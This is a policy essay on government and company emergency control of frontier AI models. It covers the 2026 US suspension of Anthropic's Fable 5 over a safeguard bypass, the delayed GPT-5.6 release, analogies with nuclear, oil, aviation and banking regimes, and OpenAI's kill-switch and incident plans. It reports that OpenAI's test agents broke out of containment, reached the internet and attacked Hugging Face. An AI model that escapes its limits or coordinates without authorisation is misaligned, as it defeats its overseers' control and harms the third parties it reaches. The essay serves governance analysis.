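The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official describes hours of talks early that Friday in which the administration tried to get the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic describes a 1 p.m. call, Washington time, in which the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" and was told nothing more about the threat.

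The 90-minute deadline applied to that request, and Anthropic let it expire. The order itself came at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and took effect immediately. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

Officials say Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Both accounts could be roughly true if Anthropic kept the model running while arguing that there was little to fix.

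Lutnick seems to have wanted a complete withdrawal. When Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evening that the order meant the company couldn't make the model available, Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

### Export law as a recall power

Export-control law lets the Commerce Department restrict technology that has both civilian and military uses. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The department can also send a company a private "is informed" letter, which requires it to apply for a licence, effective immediately and without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had often used such letters to control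 chip exports to particular Chinese buyers, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein considered the legal authority plausible, but in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) he doubted that using a model over the internet is an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, and the model's weights never leave Anthropic's servers. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend them. An order limited to the weights would have spared ordinary users and mainly affected Anthropic's foreign staff.

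Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that he cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but restricted foreigners everywhere. He didn't say which military use the models made possible.

The government's best argument for treating access to a model as an export is probably that access can transfer the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. The Harvard essay finds this argument weak, because the same rules let companies share a program's machine-readable code with foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled engineer could partly reconstruct the original source code from it. The department had advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export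 rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It changed course in November with a rule on remote access to advanced chips, but that rule leaves open whether using a model counts as an export.

None of this slowed the withdrawal. thezvi thought that Anthropic would plausibly win if a judge considered the merits, but that suing would mostly end its chances of a political settlement. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. A legally doubtful order can work about as well as a sound one against a developer that loses customers every day its model is offline.

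### How serious the bypass was

David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, publicly made the government's case. He said a partner trusted by both sides had found a grave flaw that could make a cyber weapon operable, and he accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

The worry was reasonable given what officials knew that Friday. Fable 5 was Mythos 5 behind filters, so the public's safety depended on the filters working, and a modest demonstration could have been the first sign of a larger flaw. A pause is also reversible, unlike many cyberattacks. Relations between the administration and Anthropic were already poor. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had threatened export controls about two weeks earlier because Anthropic had given Mythos access to a foreign entity that the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party.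 A source close to Anthropic said the company ended that access without needing to be threatened.

Anthropic responded the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, which revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic suspected that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that recalling models over narrow bypasses would halt essentially every new release in the industry.

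By 30 June, Anthropic had more evidence. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the one exploit demonstrated in the Amazon report.

The company ran these tests on its own product, but some outside evidence supports them. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined the original and improved safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

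The government has published no technical case in reply. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. His answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of CAISI's view of the safeguards, unless CAISI changed its view or officials relied on information that is still secret.

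The public evidence therefore supports Anthropic's view of how dangerous the bypass was, but that doesn't mean the company was right to leave the model running. Even thezvi, who considered the alleged bypass trivial, thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked and made its case afterwards. The case was much stronger for stopping the model for a few days while people tested the claim than for keeping it offline for nearly three weeks.

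### Who lost access

The order was written to cover foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, but every customer lost both models, even the American organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems. According to DW, the New York Times called the order "unusually expansive" because it could also shut out Anthropic's staff in allied countries such as Canada and the United Kingdom. Rozenshtein pointed out that a ban on foreign staff might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Britain asked for an exemption and the administration refused.

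The order was also narrower than a general power to stop a model, because Anthropic's American employees could still run both models internally. Like the EU's power to take a model off the market, it would probably not have covered the internal tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

Nobody has published a figure for the cost of the withdrawal. More than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. In The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), the policy researcher Helen Toner called export control "very poorly suited" to the government's aim because it kept allies from using the models for cyber defence just when they were meant to. The security expert Alex Stamos told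 The Verge that companies were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States.

The damage could easily have been worse. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so customers could use those instead. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have depended on it. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year would be a much harder test of this kind of order.

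### The terms of the return

On 18 June, four members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick what criteria would determine whether access was restored and who would apply them. They requested an answer by 26 June. That day, Lutnick instead wrote to Anthropic and partly lifted the controls.

Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter credits the company with "significant progress" and a commitment to work with the government on protocols for releases, but gives no details. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". The model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense because the government knew who would use it.

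Fable 5 took longer. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and CAISI tested it. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

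Perez regards this as a structured reopening, done in stages and conditioned on evidence, which existing laws on stopping AI almost entirely neglect. That description fits at least the order of events, since a public body tested the repair before the public regained access to the model. By contrast, no outsider is known to have checked OpenAI's repairs before it restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

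But nobody outside the talks could tell what would be enough. On the first night an official had told Axios that the model must stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own national security systems. Better safeguards on Fable 5 would not help meet that condition. Anthropic's account of the return doesn't mention the condition. It describes the new classifier and the company's promises to give officials earlier access to important new models, alert them to serious jailbreaks, set up teams to work on government priorities and supply computing power for government research.

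These promises cover much more than the one bypass. Some extend work Anthropic was already doing, and it isn't public whether Lutnick demanded any of them. But without written restart conditions, a government can hold out for concessions that have little to do with the danger, and the company has a strong reason to agree.

### A decision with no appeal

Kessler told the House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review companies' applications for export licences, but an "is informed" letter requires no formal sign-off from them. The House members had asked about a different requirement, in a law on emerging technologies that the letter also relied on. They read that law as calling for an interagency process and public notice before the department identifies a technology to control.

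The government has published no procedure for contesting such an order. In August, five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration to set one out, with notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, deadlines for decisions and a route to reconsideration or appeal. They also asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk.

Anthropic negotiated in place of an appeal. It sent senior technical staff to Washington, and Amodei could speak to Lutnick directly. A smaller developer might not have that access. Personal relations also seem to have mattered, since one source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might come down to a change of attitude at the company.

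In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic accepted that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, took much the same position and judged that this decision did not follow a clear, rules-based process.

The government acted quickly despite having no procedure. Less than five hours passed between Lutnick's letter and the end of public access, less time than OpenAI's responders took to begin stopping test runs after the alert of 19 July. The missing procedure affected the quality of the decision more than its speed, because no step required anyone to test Amazon's finding against other models before the order went out. Anthropic did that comparison itself, when its product was already under threat.

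A single case is little evidence of how well such an order would work elsewhere. Anthropic is an American company that obeyed at once and ran the models through services it could switch off. Lutnick could not have done the same to an open-weight model or a Chinese developer. The security decision also cannot be separated from the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated.

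### OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order, the government got a similar result from OpenAI by asking. The White House's cyber and science offices wanted the company to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 while they worked out how to test new models. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Lutnick called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to advise against even a limited launch until other agencies had signed off, according to Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*.

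OpenAI launched a limited preview on 26 June. The Information reported that Altman had told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI kept experts in Washington to answer questions. The full release followed on 9 July.

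| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Export-control order | Request from two White House offices |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who had access | No customers until 26 June, then approved users of Mythos 5 | About 20 approved organisations |
| Reason | A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards | Officials were still designing their tests |
| Time until general availability | 19 days for Fable 5 | 13 days |
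| Published criteria for ending it | None | None |

*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports the figure of 20 organisations. The delay disrupted far less than the order did because the service had not yet launched, so no customers lost access.

Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements it has signed with developers since August 2024. A White House official said OpenAI had never needed permission to release a model. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios in *Scoop* (2026), adding that the timing of releases was entirely up to companies. The June executive order likewise disclaims any licensing of new models.

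OpenAI was nevertheless deciding whether to agree while its main rival's best models were offline. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could compel the next company to cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The order against Anthropic probably made OpenAI more willing to agree, though OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since it described the preview as the strongest path to a wide release.

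Both interventions concerned who could use a model outside the company that developed it. On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the internal cyber evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The limits on customers had never covered those evaluations. Late the same day, OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 to everyone.

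## How nuclear plants, oil spills, aircraft and banks divide control

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, officials had no written standard of evidence to meet, and Anthropic had no list of conditions for getting the restriction lifted. Several older industries settle both matters before an emergency. They differ in who holds the controls and how far the state can intervene, and at least one crisis has exposed weaknesses in each industry's rules.

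### Nuclear plants: a fixed clock for the operator

In the United States, the company that runs a reactor keeps running it during an accident. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) monitors the response and can issue orders. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency plans* bars the NRC from issuing an initial operating licence until it finds that the company's plan would protect the public. The code's *Appendix E to Part 50* requires the plan to set out the authority of whoever takes charge. The company must also show that staff with emergency jobs have no other duties that would delay them.

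The triggers are "emergency action levels", readings and plant conditions such as the pressure inside the containment building. They sort events into four classes. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Incident Response* describes the most serious class, a general emergency, as one in which fuel in the reactor core is suffering severe damage or is about to. The company agrees on the initial levels with state and local governments, and the NRC approves them. The company reviews the levels with those governments every year and needs the NRC's approval to replace the whole scheme.

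The operator has 15 minutes to declare an emergency once instruments show that the plant has crossed an emergency action level. It may not use that time as a "grace period" to fix the plant and avoid a declaration. After declaring, it has 15 minutes to notify state and local governments. It must then notify the NRC immediately, and no more than an hour after the declaration, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*. In all but the mildest class of emergency, it must also activate a data link to the NRC within that hour. The operator must keep a line open if the NRC asks, and report any plant behaviour it doesn't understand.

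OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for dealing with severe alerts is similar. But OpenAI wrote that rule and can withdraw it, and no public authority is known to have approved what counts as severe.

Reactor operators also have to report near misses. They have eight hours to tell the NRC about any condition that could have disabled a system needed to shut down the reactor. Most parts of California's definition of a critical safety incident require actual harm, so a comparable failure in an AI company's sandbox can go unreported.

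The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assesses the plant independently, but the company operating it keeps the main responsibility for controlling the accident. According to the NRC's *Incident Response Plan*, the agency may issue an order directing the company's work on site "in rare and unusual circumstances". The chair can assume the whole commission's emergency powers, so an order doesn't have to wait for a vote. State and local officials decide whether people outside the plant should evacuate, and neither the company nor the NRC can order an evacuation of the public.

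Staff on shift also have authority. For reactors licensed under the newest federal rules, the Code of Federal Regulations lets a senior operator approve a departure from the licence when public safety urgently requires it and staff can see no adequate alternative within its terms. The frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish give no comparable power to anyone on night duty.

### Fukushima's broken chain of command

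Japan had a similar division on paper when an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011. The plant's owner, TEPCO, was supposed to handle the reactors and report through a nearby emergency centre to the nuclear regulator, which would inform the prime minister's office, but the centre had also lost power. TEPCO's chairman and president were both away and unreachable. The company's accident manual assumed that staff could read their instruments.

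Japan's prime minister, Naoto Kan, had to declare an emergency before the official response could begin. Kan wasn't fully aware of this, according to NAIIC, an independent commission that parliament set up. He declared the emergency two hours after TEPCO's notice and had spent part of that time at a meeting of party leaders.

Kan's office was receiving little information, so it began contacting TEPCO and the plant directly, and on 12 March Kan flew to the site. That evening he asked whether pumping seawater into one of the reactors could restart the nuclear reaction. None of the several nuclear experts in the room gave a proper answer, according to the *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) by the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations. A TEPCO executive who was present then telephoned the plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, and pressed him to stop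 pumping while the prime minister's office considered the matter. Yoshida needed the water to cool the reactor, so he quietly kept pumping.

The two inquiries disagree about how much harm the interference did. NAIIC concluded that Kan's visit took up the time of people dealing with the damaged reactors and confused the chain of command. The government-appointed investigation committee found that the visit apparently didn't delay the venting of the reactors, though it questioned why Kan, the supreme commander, had left the capital. NAIIC also thought that, given the poor preparation, nobody could have changed the course of events once the plant had lost all power. If so, the interference worsened an already bad response but didn't cause the meltdowns.

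Even so, both inquiries recommended much the same division of control. The operator should take charge on site because it knows the plant best. The investigation committee would let the state order specific action there only if the state judged the operator's response wrong or inadequate. NAIIC wanted governments to concentrate on protecting people outside the plant, and argued that public safety shouldn't depend on the abilities of the prime minister at the time.

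The state needs a lot of information to make that judgment. In 2011 hardly anyone at the regulator's emergency centre knew that TEPCO's head office was following events at the plant by video link, and nobody thought of installing a terminal there. On 15 March the government set up a joint headquarters inside TEPCO's offices, which gave officials better access to information but had no legal authority.

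Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012. Japanese Law Translation's current text of the *Act on Special Measures for Responding to Nuclear Disasters* (1999) still lets the head of the emergency headquarters give instructions to a nuclear operator, but those instructions can't cover the new regulator's technical judgments about a plant's safety.

### Oil spills: the polluter works under federal command

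American law gives the government a much larger role in an oil spill from the start. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, Congress required the owner or operator responsible for a spill to take part in the clean-up and pay for it. A federal on-scene coordinator, usually a Coast Guard officer for spills at sea, commands the response. If the spill may pose a substantial threat to public health or welfare, the coordinator "shall direct all federal, state, or private actions" against it, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). The government can also clean up the spill itself and recover the cost.

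Those powers were in force when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers. Oil flowed from BP's well into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. BP had the engineers and the money to hire any ship or equipment it needed. The government's knowledge of deep wells was in the Minerals Management Service. According to *Stopping the Spill*, a draft staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, the agency had at most four or five people in Houston overseeing BP's efforts. One of them worked more than 80 hours a week and still missed over half of the engineering meetings.

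BP wrote a detailed procedure for each operation at the wellhead. Officials in Houston helped identify the hazards and approved the text. The agency's managers in Louisiana then approved it again, and the Coast Guard coordinator gave final permission. The government could therefore veto any step, but the agency's staff didn't suggest alternatives or judge whether a step was likely to work. When senior officials asked two of them what they would do if the government took over, both said they would hire a major oil company.

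The government did make a difference. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar insisted that BP drill a second relief well as a backup to the first. Thad Allen, the Coast Guard admiral who led the national response, issued 17 directives to BP, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *National Incident Commander's Report* (2010). But the coordinator, despite having ample legal power on the first day, had too few experts to use it well. Government scientists took a crash course in petroleum engineering and gradually learned to supervise BP's work properly, while the well was still leaking.

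BP's own information was faulty too. It first hoped to close the blowout preventer, a stack of sealing devices on top of the well. Engineers took nearly ten days to learn that they had been operating the wrong part, because Transocean, the rig's owner, had altered the stack without properly recording the change. OpenAI's ten-day search for versions of its research model suggests a similar weakness.

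Companies already had to plan for a "worst case discharge", which the U.S. Code defines for an offshore facility as the largest foreseeable spill in adverse weather. But BP's initial exploration plan listed only one method of stopping a blowout, a relief well, which takes months to drill. The commission's staff suggested afterwards that oil companies write detailed plans for stopping deep-water blowouts, and that the government review those plans and hire more petroleum engineers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, government praised for inventive response to oil spill* (2010).

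The division of control also drew public anger. Many people didn't trust BP, which had caused the spill, to put the environment ahead of its shareholders, and didn't realise that it was working under federal direction. Allen described this as the "political and social nullification" of the national plan, but still thought the plan's structure was sound. The public would probably react the same way if an AI developer were in charge of containing its own escaped model. Officials could reduce that distrust by explaining beforehand who gives the orders.

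### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

Airlines operate the planes and manufacturers know most about how they work, but neither can put a new type of airliner into service until a regulator has certified it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can also stop a certified type from flying. If the agency finds an emergency that affects air safety, it may issue an order immediately, with or without notice. Perez cites this emergency power as an example of how a regulator can stop an operation without asking a court.

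The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia on 10 March had killed 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading. China grounded the type on 11 March and the European Union on 12 March. On 12 March, the FAA still said it had found no systemic problem and no basis for a grounding. It changed its position the next day, citing evidence from the wreckage and better satellite data, which pointed to similarities between the two flights.

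Critics attacked the FAA for being slower than other regulators that week, but its delay before the second crash did more harm. In November 2018 the agency had ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. In December it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA judged that the instructions would keep the risk acceptable while Boeing rewrote the software, so it let the planes fly. A House of Representatives committee later found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. The agency had also delegated much of its certification work to Boeing's employees.

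People often carry on even when the rules require them to stop. Pilots, for example, must break off an unstable landing approach and try again, but Perez cites a finding that they do so only about 3% of the time.

The MAX returned much more slowly than Fable 5, and through a more open process. The FAA published its proposed conditions in August 2020 and invited public comment. It lifted the grounding order that November, after 20 months, once it had approved new software and pilot training. Other countries decided for themselves, and Chinese airlines didn't resume MAX flights until January 2023.

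### Closing Silicon Valley Bank

Bank regulators can take control of a bank away from its managers. Under American law, the measures become more severe as a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, shrinks. An undercapitalised bank must submit a plan to restore its capital and faces limits on growth and dividends. If its tangible equity (roughly, its physical and financial assets minus its debts) falls to 2% of total assets, regulators must generally appoint a receiver or conservator within 90 days. A receiver, usually the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), takes over from the directors and executives and can sell the bank or wind it up.

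The thresholds did not prevent the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. The bank had bought long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose, but it could leave most of those losses out of its regulatory capital, so it officially remained well capitalised. On 8 March it announced a loss on bond sales and a plan to raise money. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and were set to withdraw about $100 billion more on 10 March. That morning, California's banking regulator closed the bank and appointed the FDIC as receiver.

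The receivership worked much better than the thresholds. By Monday 13 March, customers could reach their money through a temporary bank run by a chief executive the FDIC had chosen. The government also had to protect deposits above the normal insurance limit to stop the panic from spreading. Over the same weekend, the Bank of England arranged the sale of the British subsidiary to HSBC for £1.

Supervisors had known about many of the bank's weaknesses. In its April 2023 review, the Federal Reserve counted 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks, and acknowledged that supervisors hadn't done enough to get them fixed. A fixed ratio was supposed to prevent this kind of hesitation, but it measured the wrong thing. California could close the bank because the law also gave it other grounds, including the bank's inability to pay its depositors. The compute thresholds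 in American AI laws have a flaw similar to the ratio's.

### Cruise and the missing footage

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023 partly because of a dispute about evidence. On 2 October, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle ran over the pedestrian and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging them about 20 feet (6 metres).

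According to the state's motor vehicle department, the footage Cruise showed it the next day ended at the first stop. The department said it learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise said it had shown the full video from the start. Lawyers hired by Cruise and its owner, General Motors, later reported that staff had tried to play the whole video to regulators, but poor internet connections had interfered in several meetings and staff hadn't pointed out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

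The department suspended the permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Its grounds included danger to the public and misrepresentation of safety information. The second ground could be useful for AI, because a regulator needs much less technical knowledge to show that a company left out part of a record than to show that its system is dangerous. The suspension still allowed Cruise to test its cars with a human driver on board, so it could work on the problem without exposing the public to driverless cars.

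### The five arrangements compared

| Industry | Who holds the controls | What brings in the authority | What it may order | What happened in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | The licensed operator | Plant readings agreed in advance | Specific action on site, in rare cases | Fukushima: the prime minister's office bypassed the planned chain of command |
| Oil spills | The responsible party, under a federal coordinator | A spill, or a substantial threat of one | Any action against the spill; the government may also do the work | Deepwater Horizon: officials could command BP but lacked the expertise to supervise it |
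| Aircraft | Airlines, with the manufacturer's technical support | An emergency, in the regulator's judgment | An immediate grounding | 737 MAX: the FAA grounded the type only after a second crash |
| Banks | Managers, until a receiver replaces them | Capital ratios, insolvency or inability to pay | Limits on business, then closure | Silicon Valley Bank: the ratios missed the danger, but the receivership worked |
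| Driverless taxis in California | The permit holder | Danger to the public, or misrepresentation | Suspension of the permit | Cruise: the state acted after 22 days and a dispute over footage |

### What AI regulators lack

Most of these powers depend on a licence or permit. Frontier developers need neither in the United States, so no regulator approves their emergency plans beforehand. This is the largest gap, and closing it would require legislation. Clean-up duties in oil spill law are a partial exception because they apply to whoever is responsible for the spill, with or without a licence. An AI law could similarly apply to any company whose model breaks into somebody else's systems.

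Regulators also lack people inside AI companies. NRC resident inspectors have offices at nuclear plants, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires operators to give them immediate access to the site. The closest equivalent in AI is Anthropic and OpenAI's September 2026 promise to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that independent evaluators can look and warn but have no authority to stop anything.

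Working closely with a company can also weaken a regulator. NAIIC, the Japanese parliament's inquiry into the Fukushima accident, found that the nuclear regulator had told operators they didn't need to consider a prolonged loss of power, then asked them to write the justification for that decision. Inspectors inside an AI company would need pay, careers and reporting lines that don't depend on the company.

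Rehearsal is easier for AI developers to copy. The NRC tests its response many times a year, whereas Z.ai is the only developer in the Future of Life Institute's comparison that described a full live drill. But exercises prepare people only for what the organisers think of. The United States had a national programme for rehearsing its oil spill plan, yet the government was still surprised when the public refused to accept BP's role.

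AI companies can already measure many warning signs. A connection to the internet from a sealed test, for example, is as clear a signal as a pressure reading in a reactor. But the companies have no agreement with a public authority on which signals count as an emergency. Some dangers, such as a model that hides its aims, cannot yet be measured reliably, and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank shows the risk of relying only on what is easy to measure.

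### Speed, copies and borders

The July breach gives only limited support to the objection that AI moves too fast for these rules, because a reactor operator's half-hour would have run out long before OpenAI's responders began stopping test runs on 19 July.

Speed is a bigger problem for a public takeover. California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank in about a day, but only after depositors had withdrawn $42 billion. If an AI system could cause comparable damage in minutes, only an automatic stop would be fast enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices reach a preset level, so nobody has to decide during a panic.

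Regulators know where every commercial reactor is and can identify every airliner by its registration. But someone can copy a model's weights without anything going missing, so a regulator couldn't be sure of shutting down every copy.

Control of an AI agent is also more scattered than control of a plant. Perez compares this to railways, which manage a similar problem through rulebooks and controllers who coordinate the trains. But an agent, unlike a train, might find its own way around an attempt to stop it.

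Perez's comparison with chemical plants is more encouraging. An abrupt shutdown there can cause an explosion, so trained operators follow a set sequence of steps to bring the process to a safe state. Engineers could design a similar sequence in advance for stopping an agent partway through a task.

National borders also weaken the analogy. China and the EU could keep the 737 MAX out without waiting for the FAA because countries control their own airspace. Britain could deal with Silicon Valley Bank's local subsidiary because it was a separate British company. A country under attack from AI agents on foreign servers can block some traffic and sanction the developer, but it can't order the servers shut down. It would need help from the country where the agents are running. The aviation and banking cases depended on arrangements governments had made years earlier.

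The Fukushima inquiries' distinction between the plant and the outside world is also difficult to apply to AI, since neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could contain the whole July breach alone. An AI version of the rule would have to assign responsibility for both the agents and the machines they reach.

### Regimes that grew out of accidents

The older industries didn't begin with complete systems either. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, an inquiry urged the NRC to publish a policy on whether and when it would take over recovery work from a company, according to the agency's *Item B-71 Incident Response*. In 1980 the NRC decided to require operators to report serious events by telephone within an hour. Congress wrote the bank capital rules after a wave of failures in the 1980s. Europe adopted its first directive on major chemical accidents after a toxic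 release at Seveso, Italy, in 1976. Perez recounts that it strengthened the directive after disasters at Bhopal and Toulouse.

Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older control mechanisms and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. Banking supervision, for instance, started as an agreement among the banks being supervised, and legislation later made it binding. This is reasonable evidence that a partial system can grow, though a list of mechanisms people still remember probably omits many that began the same way and disappeared.

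Learning from accidents means suffering the harm first, and it doesn't always work. Japan wrote its nuclear emergency law after a fatal accident at Tokaimura in 1999, and the arrangements failed at Fukushima twelve years later. Learning this way also requires the first serious accident to be survivable, which people worried about losing control of AI doubt. The July breach did less harm by comparison, since nobody is known to have been injured, and investigators could learn from it by reconstructing much of what the agents did.

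Some of the older rules could be applied to AI with little change. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refinery employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and to authorize the qualified operator in charge of a unit to order one. A similar rule at OpenAI would have made clear who could stop the test run on 27 June.

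## Writing the division of control into a plan

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI set out to write down who decides what in an emergency. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI announced a protocol for misaligned models. The company is adding the protocol to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. It promised four things:

- triggers graded by severity, covering attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and breaches of another company's security controls;
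- a route for escalating warnings, whether they come from a monitor or an employee;
- a more specific list of the teams that must take part in a response;
- decision rights over pausing activity, isolating systems, notifying affected parties and approving restoration.

In the same report, OpenAI assigned part of the last item. Staff paged about a severe alert must pause the experiment under the 30-minute rule, and may also end it themselves. The company was also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. The report doesn't identify who contacts victims or who approves a restart.

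### What OpenAI has published since

Much of the later material concerns tools for detecting trouble and stopping models. The main one is Control Room, which OpenAI announced on 9 November. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each research job gets an identification number, and the software running the model checks that number with Control Room before producing any output. Once a person or a monitor cancels the number, output for that job stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, no job gets any output.

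OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system connects every research job that runs a model, which should make it easier to find every copy than it was in July. But a faster switch would have saved little time then, because more than five hours passed between the alert and the first stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that someone or something must still decide to intervene. It adds that OpenAI has not said how often it has used the switch or how many false alerts led to a stop.

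OpenAI has automated that decision in one case. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and its systems stop the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In late May, by contrast, staff saw agents reach the internet, but the runs continued.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI says only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group.

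OpenAI's framework of 16 September covers public disclosure. Any employee can flag a case, and senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but set no timetable for complex ones. A breach like July's would presumably count as complex and so have no timetable.

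### A plan for an invented developer

The example plan below is for an invented company, Quillmere. A real developer would need to adjust the times and job titles. The plan covers models that Quillmere trains and tests internally, so no customer loses service when a run stops.

| Level | Observable trigger | Who may stop it alone | Time limit | Who must be told | Who approves a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
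| 1. Failed attempt | An agent tries to pass a limit and the limit holds | Any researcher on the run; the security responder on call | Review within one working day | The run's lead and the security team | The run's lead |
| 2. Internal breach | An agent passes a limit inside Quillmere's network, or agents meant to work apart exchange messages | The security responder on call | Pause after 30 minutes unless someone shows the alert is false | Heads of security and safety, within 2 hours | Head of safety |
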